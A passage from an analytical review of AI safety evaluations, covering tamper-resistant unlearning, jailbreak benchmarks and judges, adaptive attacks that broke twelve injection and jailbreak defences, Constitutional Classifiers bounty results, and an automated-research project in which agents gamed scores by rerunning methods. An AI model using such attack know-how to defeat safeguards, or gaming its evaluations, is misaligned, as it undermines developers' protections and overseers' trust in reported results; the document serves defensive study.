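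Qi and colleagues also found side effects that the original tests had missed. TAR cut the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 74% to below 5%, because the model often produced nonsense. It also made the model more likely to answer harmful questions on other subjects. On one test, the share it answered rose from 22% to 58% in the first release and to 32% in the second.

### The authors' replies

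Tamirisa and colleagues investigated and found two errors, one of which was that the data meant to preserve TAR's general abilities contained a good deal of the material the model was supposed to unlearn. After they cleaned the data and retrained with the same settings, changing the prompt format no longer raised the score. The new model was also much worse at harmless biology questions, often answering with gibberish, so some of the improvement may have come from a broader loss of ability.

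The second error was that a component of the widely used Hugging Face software replaced the random seeds the team had set with a default one. The test attacks therefore presented their data in orders already used to train the defence. This meant the test was only partly held out, which made the defence look stronger than it was.

The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps, and its attacks run for 500 by default. Across 26 attacks, each run with three seeds, the defended model averaged 35.2% on the biology questions, compared with 64.9% for RMU and 70.5% for a model with no defence. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks on TAR for 1,000 steps, so they did not refute this narrower claim. However, TAR lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points across three versions of the safeguard. The revised paper acknowledges that TAR's resistance to LoRA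 and similar methods remains uneven.

The defence may work mainly by disrupting fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found that training became unstable in its first few steps, and that the attack succeeded reliably once they prevented this. Tamirisa and colleagues note that whenever TAR keeps the model's score on hazardous subjects low after an attack, the model's scores on harmless subjects are also low. Degrading the model for an attacker is a legitimate defence, but it differs from removing knowledge, and it depends on the attacker not knowing how to stabilise training.

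Rosati and colleagues had already warned that high learning rates could break the RepNoise defence. Its sensitivity to seeds has continued to complicate comparisons. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with the paper's own defence, BECON, mostly on a single seed. RepNoise had won under two attack settings, so the researchers reran those with three seeds. In one setting, RepNoise's harmfulness scores were 16, 44 and 37, while BECON's stayed between 25 and 27, so RepNoise won only on the first seed. The rerun is a useful correction, but it covered only the two settings in which BECON had lost, and the comparisons BECON won still rest on one seed.

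### Removed or hidden

Qi and colleagues propose a simple test of whether a model has really lost knowledge. If it has, fine-tuning on unrelated data should not bring the knowledge back. RepNoise failed the test after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples. TAR largely failed it after fine-tuning on the data it had been trained to retain. The TAR result is slightly weaker evidence because that data seems to have included ordinary biology, which could have helped the model answer the questions.

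*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion about other unlearning methods at about the same time, as did the forum post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. Another post, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, describes a retest of several methods that intervened on the activations without adding information. Scores on the biology questions rose substantially for RMU, and the intervention recovered 64% of the lost accuracy for a method called NPO. Random interventions produced no significant recovery, so the effect was specific. Two other methods showed no confirmed recovery, which may mean that they remove more or that the right intervention is harder to find.

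RMU has a two-term loss and a handful of settings, while TAR runs simulated attacks inside its training loop. Both left the targeted knowledge recoverable, but in Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests, the more complex TAR resisted attacks far better than RMU. Penalizing complexity would therefore have wrongly ranked RMU above TAR.

### Standardised tests in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 disputes concerned early defences on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Since then, researchers have focused on making tests comparable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which papers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent testers had confirmed several hundred at most. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found no public sign that the leading developers of open-weight models rigorously test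 what those models can do once someone removes the safeguards.

TamperBench applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which have published defences. For each model and attack, it tries 40 combinations of settings and keeps the one that makes the model most harmful without lowering its score on a test of general ability by more than 10%. An automated judge scores harmfulness from 0 to 1. Results can depend on the settings chosen, so TamperBench searches for the ones that work, as an attacker would.

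All 21 models had harm scores above 0.74 under their worst attack. Undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90, and two larger ones, of 32 and 70 billion, were no safer. The CRL defence averaged 0.85 under malicious attacks, the same as the undefended model, but it reduced harm after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. TAR lowered the worst-case harm score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 without the defence.

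Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences using the settings recommended in the original papers. To address the possible objection that they had tuned only the attacks, they tuned two of the defences as well. This sometimes helped a great deal against a deliberately weakened attack. With tuning, the Booster defence cut one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or higher with or without tuning, so better settings helped these defences resist only weaker attacks.

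TamperBench does not settle the dispute over TAR's main claim, because it tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests, not whether they have lost knowledge. The small effect it found is consistent with the modest benefit for refusal that Tamirisa and colleagues had reported, with 63.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeding after tampering, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary model.

Other groups have changed what they measure. *TamperTest* tracks a model throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, so a defence should be less likely to look good just because the testers stopped at a convenient step.

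### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to prevent the model from learning the hazardous material. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological threats. They flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, about 8% of the main training data. The stronger filter removed all flagged documents. The weaker filter did the same for the main training data, but in the final stage of training a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

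They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, retrains a finished model to scramble its activations for harmful text. Circuit breaking had done slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions before any fine-tuning, so poor tuning of that method is unlikely to explain the gap. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of the comparison because they considered it computationally demanding and delicate, and because earlier tests had found it inadequate.

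They were more careful than most with the benchmark. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. In one case, an attack on the filtered models' activations was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions but failed on the added version, which suggests that it had made the models better at guessing.

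The test was long but fairly narrow, with one main dataset, one learning rate, two runs of full fine-tuning and two of LoRA. TamperBench, by comparison, searches 40 settings per attack. The test also used few resources by an attacker's standards (about 17 hours on two processors and less than 0.1% as much text as the original training), so someone with more time and data might get further. A more basic limit of filtering is that a filtered model can still use hazardous information that appears in its prompt, for example from a web search. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with hazardous information in the prompt.

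### Simplicity or timing

Filtering is a simpler idea than TAR, but the procedure is long. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract keywords from 24,453 papers, set a threshold, trained a classifier on 198,184 documents, and trained several language models from scratch. RMU changes a few layers of a finished model in a few hundred training steps. If durability depended on a short procedure, RMU should have lasted longer.

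The timing of a safeguard explains the results better than its complexity does. RMU, circuit breaking and TAR differ greatly in complexity, but all three modify a model that has already learned the hazardous material, and fine-tuning can reverse the modification without teaching the material again. Filtering removes the material before training, so an attacker has to supply it. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, so filtering passed the test that RepNoise and TAR had failed.

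The details of the filter seem to have mattered less. The strong and weak versions removed quite different amounts of text from the final stage of training, but both produced resistant models. When O'Brien and colleagues made the method more elaborate by adding documents containing false biology, they found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the additions often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. In an earlier project that they cite, Lee and colleagues trained new models to imitate an existing one using only filtered data. This more complicated method also suppressed the unwanted ability robustly, though in much smaller models and against only 500 steps of fine-tuning.

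This evidence suggests that a safeguard's timing matters more than its simplicity, but most of the evidence on filtering comes from one team's models and one subject. Hossain and colleagues say that their software could evaluate models made safe by a lack of dangerous knowledge, but they didn't test any. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that surviving fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources. The three models it tests include SafeLM, whose developers built safety into its original training.

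## Defences against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a way of writing prompts, that gets a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. Developers defend against jailbreaks by training the model further, adding instructions to its prompt, or running filters on its inputs and outputs. Anyone who can prompt the model can try to get past these defences, but unlike the safeguards in the previous section, they do not have to survive retraining.

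Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of a set of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it as

ASR = (1/n) Σ 1[J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for some t ≤ K]

where qᵢ is one of n requests, yᵢₜ is the model's answer on attempt t, K is the number of attempts allowed, and J is a judge that returns 1 for a harmful answer. The term in brackets counts 1 if any attempt succeeds.

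### The choices behind one rate

At least five protocol choices affect the result:

- The prompts. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of the 520 requests in a popular set ask for bomb-making instructions. Another set includes a question about marijuana edibles that GPT-4 answers without any jailbreak.
- The attack budget, meaning how many attempts and how much computing power the attacker gets.
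- The judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or a language model with instructions.
- The threshold for harm. A vague answer may count as a success or a failure.
- The limit on refusing harmless requests. A defence that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

The number of attempts allowed per request can by itself decide a comparison between attacks. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, an attack given 90 attempts per request succeeds on about 60% of requests. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the model Vicuna. The first led by 32 percentage points when it had up to 25 attempts per request and the second had only one. When both had five, the first trailed by 50 points, though the researchers had also changed how it searched. They then sent Llama 2 harmful requests with no jailbreak. One attempt at each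 of 50 requests produced no harmful answers, but after 100 attempts at each, a language model acting as judge counted a success on half of them.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates are comparable only if both accurately estimate the same quantity. Comparing results across jailbreak papers is often a mistake similar to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

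### Two judges and a hundred answers

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested judges on 596 answers, about 45% of which people would call harmful. A judge's recall is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful. The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to judge harmfulness, had a recall of 97% and a precision of 84%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model given a short set of instructions, had a recall of 17% and a precision of 94%.

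| | HarmBench classifier | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged, of 45 | 44 | 8 |
| Harmless answers flagged, of 55 | 9 | 0 |
| Reported attack success rate | 53% | 8% |

A team promoting an attack would do better with the first judge, and a team promoting a defence with the second.

Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. That brings the classifier's 53% down to 44%, which is nearly right, but it leaves Qwen's figure at 8%. Dividing by recall as well gives 45% for both.

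Even the full correction can fail on a new defence, because precision depends on the share of answers that are harmful. Suppose a defence reduces that share to 2%. The classifier wrongly flags about 16% of harmless answers, so it would flag about 18% of all answers, and multiplying by the old precision would still give 15%. The real error would probably be smaller, since most of a defended model's answers are plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

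### How judges changed the conclusions

Many early jailbreak papers used phrase matching, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. Souly and colleagues compared this method and others with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On average, phrase matching scored answers 0.48 higher than people did on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ranking of the attacks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank less effective attacks higher.

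Their own judge, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the answer refuses (1 or 0) and how specific and convincing it is (each rescaled to run from 0 to 1), then computes

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Its average error was 0.01, and its ranking of the attacks had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking. Souly and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4 and got mostly empty or incoherent answers. They found that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable as well as more likely to comply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found the same loss of capability in a newer model. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of hard science questions correctly without a jailbreak, 49% under one attack and 32% under another.

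Phrase matching still gives misleading success rates. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models. Phrase matching gave one attack a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight, but a language model using StrongREJECT's instructions gave it 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read 50 of that attack's final answers and found that 31 only restated the request.

Better judges exist, and some are more elaborate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92% of one set and 95% of the other. StrongREJECT came second, with 90% and 93%, and judges that gave a single overall verdict did worse. JADES's developers had built the first set, but JADES also scored highest on the second.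 Extra steps do not always help: JailMeter, which extracts evidence from an answer before judging it, came no higher than fourth on the set its developers had built. Mu's results also weaken Gao's advice to prefer trained classifiers. Gao's language-model judges were small and had untuned instructions, while Mu used a model with 27 billion parameters.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels and found that four judges did little better than chance on answers produced under attack. But they labelled only answers that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals. Their figures therefore apply to harder cases than the more ordinary mixture behind Mu's 90%.

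Hard cases matter most when an attacker makes many attempts, because each attempt is another chance for the judge to err. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand will record a false success on 63% of requests after 1,000 independent attempts, and on nearly all after 10,000. The attack itself thus selects for the judge's errors. One of the attacks Schwinn and colleagues studied made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest once they corrected for the judge's precision.

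### Twelve defences retested

Judge errors like these mostly exaggerate how well attacks work, which would make defences look worse than they are. Weak attacks make defences look better than they are, and for published defences this effect has been much larger. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which are attacks adjusted to each defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

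| Approach | Defence | Attack success in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| Added instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
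| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | 100% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

MetaSecAlign's developers reported a 2% attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, Nasr and colleagues ran a fixed set themselves and got success rates as low as 1%, so the change of attack explains the whole difference for these two defences. They checked every successful attack by hand, so a lenient judge can't explain the difference.

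Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks overstates its protection because the list's success rate is only a lower limit on what the best attack would achieve, and may be far below it. The attacks on a public list usually date from before the defence and were aimed at other models. Developers may also have trained the defence on similar examples, in which case the list is not a held-out test. Nasr and colleagues observed that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break.

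The researchers chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work against each defence. This would be a selection effect in a paper promoting an attack, but it is reasonable when testing a defence because a real attacker can choose too. The same reasoning applies to Qi and colleagues' worst-of-five runs on RepNoise. More than 500 people also entered a competition, and they collectively succeeded on every scenario in a selected set, compared with 69% for an automated attack.

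The retest is limited as evidence about jailbreaks, because only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target them. The other ten defend against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for another person. Nasr and colleagues also ran their attacks with plenty of computing power, and in the tests of filters the attack had access to the filter's confidence score. They tested whether the defences could be broken and did not measure what resources an ordinary attacker would need. They still recommend filters as a partial measure against unsophisticated attempts.

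### The same lesson in image classification

Several of the same researchers had been through this before with adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice but a classifier gets them wrong. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Nearly all the original papers had already tested adaptive attacks, so a paper's claim to have done so is not enough. (Neither retest used a random sample of defences, so "all 13" is not a failure rate for the field.)

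Tramèr and colleagues found that complicated defences often depended on just one or two of their parts, and that extra parts could even do harm. One defence, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its developers combined it with adversarial training (training on altered images) and reported about 50% accuracy under attack. In the retest, accuracy fell to 32%, while adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%. ME-Net probably did worse because the attack used to generate its training images was too weak.

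Another defence was simple, using two checks to detect altered images, but its developers tested it with a complicated attack that combined four goals in a single formula. Their code also left out a standard step. Tramèr and colleagues found the mistake because two versions of the attack, which normally perform within a few points of each other, succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time. A simpler attack then reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero on a standard set of small photographs, and the defence detected none of the altered images.

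A simple, carefully tested defence could also fail. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected one such defence to hold, but they cut its accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best evidence that a layered defence can work comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These filters are trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, in which one filter checks the user's prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

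Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get the protected model to answer all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each answer needed at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions, though nine got answers to more than six. Sharma and colleagues think these partial successes were overstated, because the strongest reports mostly exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to match many items on the marking scheme.

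However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. Those tests used attacks prepared in advance, and the people in the bounty programme had not targeted the new version.

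A public demonstration followed. The Decoder reported that it would run from 3 to 10 February 2025. An unofficial summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, says the system held for five days. Four of 339 participants then got past all eight levels, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

The software developer Simon Willison objected to the goal of the original test because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend the goal by arguing that making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Willison's objection is stronger when the attacker already knows most of the steps and needs help with one or two.

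Cunningham and colleagues tested four later systems. The first was a rebuilt version of the two-filter design. The second replaced both filters with one that reads the prompt and answer together. The third added a low-compute filter to select which conversations the more compute-intensive one checks. The fourth, intended for everyday use, uses a linear probe on the model's activations for the first check. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and as universal if it got the model to answer all of them.

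| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe and filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system, and its filters need 3.5% as much computing power as the first system's. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four, but the counts of high-risk jailbreaks are too small to establish that. At the first system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the third system's rate, they would produce one or none almost half the time.

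The zero for the third system also needs qualifying, because experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. As in Nasr and colleagues' retest, the result depended on who was attacking. But the successful attacks on these systems took far more work than a defence must withstand to score near zero on an old list of prompts, and the filters refused very little ordinary traffic.

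### Complexity in the defence and in the evidence

Adding a layer can strengthen a defence. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks. Sharma and colleagues measured the contribution of each layer on a sample of their testers' prompts. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training, 14% with it, 2% with the prompt filter added and 0.5% with both filters. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their external filter tended to make different mistakes, which helps explain why the pair did better than two external filters.

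Those measurements used prompts written before the researchers compared the layers. An attacker targeting the whole system looks for prompts that every layer misses, so the layers' misses are no longer independent. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues were able to get past several combined filters, and they concluded that adding more filters does not solve the problem.

Complexity in the evidence, unlike complexity in the defence itself, protects nobody. The claim that a defence holds may depend on the choice of prompts, budget, judge and thresholds, and each choice gives researchers another chance to get a flattering result. The two-check image defence had few parts, but its developers' complicated test hid its weakness. Anthropic's filters have many parts, but the most informative evidence about them is fairly simple: how long paid attackers worked, how many questions they got answered,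 and how often the filters refused ordinary users. That evidence still relies on an automated marking scheme and a half-detail threshold, which are both fragile choices.

A complicated defence also has more places for mistakes. During Anthropic's first bounty programme, one report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens after the answer filter had flagged them. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers, which is fair when judging the classifiers alone, but the defence as a whole still failed.

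## Whether complexity explains the failures, and how to discount for it

If complexity explained the failures, the lines of research with the most protocol choices should have done worst on retest. The table compares the five lines, using the best-known result or group of results from each.

| Case | Open choices | Alternatives the original team tried | Held-out test | On retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
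| Steering (CAA) | About 6 | Every layer, two model sizes, seven behaviours | Partly: new questions, but the team also used them to pick the layer | Average effect held, but about a third of inputs moved the wrong way |
| Concept injection | At least 11 | Several models, layers, strengths and prompts | No | Detection appeared in open models, but naming the concept was much weaker |
| Probing (CCS) | About 5 | Six models, ten datasets, misleading prompts | Yes, on questions from the same datasets | Probes often found some other prominent feature instead of truth |
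| Tamper resistance (TAR) | More than 6 | 28 attacks | Partly: a software fault reused data orders from training | Attacks succeeded with other data orders and settings |
| Jailbreak and injection defences | At least 5 | Often a fixed list of attacks | Doubtful where the defence had trained on similar attacks | Adaptive attacks succeeded 71% to 100% of the time |

The counts are rough, because two readers would divide the same experiment into different numbers of choices, and the figure for jailbreak defences covers only how researchers score them. Still, the number of choices predicts the outcomes poorly. The basic observation in concept injection held up even though that experiment had the most choices, while all twelve jailbreak defences broke despite having among the fewest. Five cases are also too few to show whether the number of choices matters, since five items fall into a perfect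 order by chance once in 120 times.

A pattern that fits better is that the retests that found problems changed something the original team had held fixed. Tan and colleagues looked at individual inputs, where Panickssery and colleagues had reported averages. Singh and colleagues added trials in which something other than an injection was unusual. Farquhar and colleagues introduced a feature more conspicuous than truth for the probes to detect. Qi and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning data, and Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt. Some of this is inevitable, because a retest that changes nothing can catch only errors and chance results. But this pattern suggests asking which choices a team left untested, rather than how many it made.

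### Rival explanations

Selection after seeing the results explains little of the trouble in these five cases. The average effect of steering, the drop in scores after RMU and Lindsey's detection rate were all too large for a search through settings to have produced them from noise. Searching inflated some numbers, such as Da Silva and colleagues' best scores for function vectors. At least with samples this large, searching exaggerates real effects more often than it produces false ones.

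Testing on few models did more damage to the results. DoLa made two old models more truthful, but none of the eight others that Da Silva and colleagues tried. This explanation only partly competes with complexity, because the choice of model is part of the protocol. Teams often leave that choice untested because trying more models takes time and money.

Weak baselines explain several disappointing results in probing. The loss function in CCS added about one point over PCA on the same contrast pairs, and sparse autoencoders lost more than half of their apparent wins once ordinary probes could read the whole text. Complexity is partly responsible, because developers of an elaborate method have more settings to tune in their own method. But the flaw is in the comparison, and a fair comparison gives the right answer for the same elaborate method.

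Adversaries who adapt are by far the best explanation for why safeguards fail. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching held up against a fixed list of attacks but not against adaptive ones, even though the defences were no more complicated in the second case. They are also about as simple as a defence can be, since they only add text to the prompt, yet they did no better than trained filters.

Most of what went wrong with concept injection and CCS was overstated interpretation. Even if the numbers in both cases had held up under every reasonable change of settings, they might not have ruled out a more mundane explanation. CUT, the forerunner of RMU, also had real results but a wrong explanation for them.

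So the number of choices explains few of these failures. Individual fragile choices explain some, including the layer used in the failed test of concept injection on Llama 3.1 405B and the data order in the tests of RepNoise. Some discount may still be reasonable, but a narrower one than a general distrust of complicated papers.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

Researchers usually retest a safety finding because somebody doubts it or because it matters a great deal. Four of five retested findings fail in some respect, but that rate may not hold for safety findings in general, so it is not a reliable starting point for judging a new paper.

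Suppose 20 of 100 findings are unsound. Researchers retest 8 of the 20 unsound findings (40%), because those look suspicious, and 8 of the 80 sound ones (10%). Half of the retests fail, although only a fifth of the findings are unsound. The failure rate among published retests can be even higher, because a failed replication of a famous result is easier to publish than a successful one.

The choice of which papers to retest can also distort the link between complexity and failure, in either direction. If people retest complicated papers on the slightest suspicion but simple ones only when something looks badly wrong, simple papers will seem to fail more often. If complicated papers are too expensive to retest, their faults will go unnoticed.

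### For and against a penalty

A penalty can be useful even if complexity causes none of the failures. Readers need a visible sign of unreliability because the things that matter most are often invisible. If a paper mentions three choices, they cannot tell whether the team made three or thirteen, or how many settings it abandoned. Checking is also slow and expensive. The median cost of rerunning one of ICML's selected papers in full is about $8,900, and checking experiments on the internals of a closed model may be impossible. Raff's records also offer some support for a penalty, since the odds of reproducing the longest methods were less than a quarter of the odds for the shortest.

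The trouble is that many of the steps that make a study complicated are there to make it reliable. Take a team that tries ten independent pipelines and has a 40% chance of a false success. If it then tests its best pipeline once on fresh data, and reports a finding only if both stages succeed, the false-positive rate falls to 0.40 × 0.05, or 2%. Assume that the search always finds a real effect and that the fresh test has 80% power. With a prior of 30%,

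confidence = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.02) = 94%

Without the second stage, the reader's confidence would be about 50%. The longer experiment deserves much more trust than that, and more than a single planned test, which gives 87%. Extra seeds and control conditions also lengthen the methods section while removing ways for the result to be wrong.

Raff had much more success reproducing papers that gave their hyperparameters, so a reader who marks papers down for each listed setting will tend to penalize the more reproducible ones. If enough readers did this, authors would list fewer settings.

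Simple methods aren't much safer. CAA is just a subtraction and an addition, yet it pushed many inputs in the wrong direction. PCA has no loss function to argue about, yet in Farquhar and colleagues' test it picked up on the irrelevant word "Banana". Some real effects also appear only in a narrow range of settings. A reader who heavily discounted results for that would have dismissed one such effect, concept injection in Llama 3.1 405B. A narrow range is a good reason to doubt that a technique will transfer, but it gives little reason to doubt the original result.

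### A heavy search that passed its tests

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a project that would fare badly under a crude penalty for complexity. Working with Anthropic, the researchers had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes and test it on three to five benchmarks. The agents tried 1,601 methods in total.

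The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

so raising a benchmark from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean across benchmarks, which falls to zero if any one of them fails to improve. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success), according to Chen and colleagues.

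They acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. The bias grows with the noise. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise in each score had a standard deviation of three points, the best would look about eight points better than it was. That would be a large share of the 26% for sycophancy but would make little difference to the 96%.

The project is a useful test case because the researchers tested the methods again after the search. They hid one benchmark per fault from the agents, and on these held-out benchmarks the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. If the methods had no effect, this would happen about once in 1,024 times. The researchers then picked the leading method with the best held-out score for each fault, so that benchmark was no longer a clean test of the chosen method. For the final test they used Petri, an auditing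 tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour from another. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every fault and conversation length. The gains on the held-out benchmarks also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues built other precautions into the search. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any result, and could not edit the description afterwards. A monitoring program compared the description with the code and rejected any description that left out a setting needed to repeat the run. Another monitor found 39 cases of cheating. In 26 of them, an agent reran an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. One of these reruns reached the top three for its fault, but none of the methods the researchers reported involved cheating.

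The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the complexity of every method from 1 to 100. Complexity and score were correlated because both rose as each search went on. Among methods from the same stage of a search, however, the correlation weakened or reversed, so the added complexity was apparently mostly a by-product of searching for longer. This is evidence about whether complex methods score well, but not about whether their scores hold up, because the researchers did not report the audit results by complexity.

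The claim that the methods largely preserved the models' general abilities is less well supported. The test rejected a method only if its score was clearly below the untrained model's, and it would usually miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 points. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but all ten are unlikely to be due to chance. The probability of that is somewhat higher than 1 in 1,024, because the ten faults share five models, and one baseline score that was high by luck could make several methods look worse. This claim deserves a much larger discount than the claim about safety, even though both come from the same search with the same number of choices.

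### A discount for untested fragile choices

These cases suggest a rule that ignores the number of steps and charges only for choices that could change the conclusion. Let C₀ be the reader's confidence that the result is not a fluke, from Bayes' rule, after any allowance for selection. For each choice i, let fᵢ be the chance that another competent team, making that choice its own way, would reach a different conclusion. If the choices are independent,

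confidence = C₀ × (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_k)

The result is the reader's confidence that the finding is real and would hold under another team's choices. A step with no reasonable alternative has f = 0, so such steps don't lower that confidence, however many a paper has.

The reader has to estimate each f. In the SCORE programme, reanalysts reached the original conclusion 74% of the time. If each of them made about five independent choices, each choice had roughly a 6% chance of changing the conclusion, since 0.94⁵ is about 0.73. We can use 6% for an ordinary untested choice, 25% for an untested choice of a kind that has changed conclusions in similar work, and 1% for a choice that the team varied without changing the conclusion. The 25% and the 1% are judgements, and people who know a subject well should replace them with their own estimates.

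Consider two invented papers, each claiming that a steering vector makes a chatbot less sycophantic. Both report a single planned comparison, so C₀ is 87% for both. Paper A lists twelve choices and tried at least one alternative for each, with the same conclusion every time. Paper B describes a short, clean experiment with four choices and reports no alternatives. Two of its choices, the layer and the judge, are the kinds of choice that have overturned results elsewhere. The other two are the training prompts, which mattered little in Braun and colleagues' tests of CAA, and the seed.

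| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 12 | 4 |
| Choices varied | 12 | 0 |
| Value of f | 1% each | 25%, 25%, 6%, 6% |
| Chance of surviving another team's choices | 89% | 50% |
| Confidence after the discount | 77% | 43% |
| Confidence if every choice cost a flat 5% | 47% | 71% |

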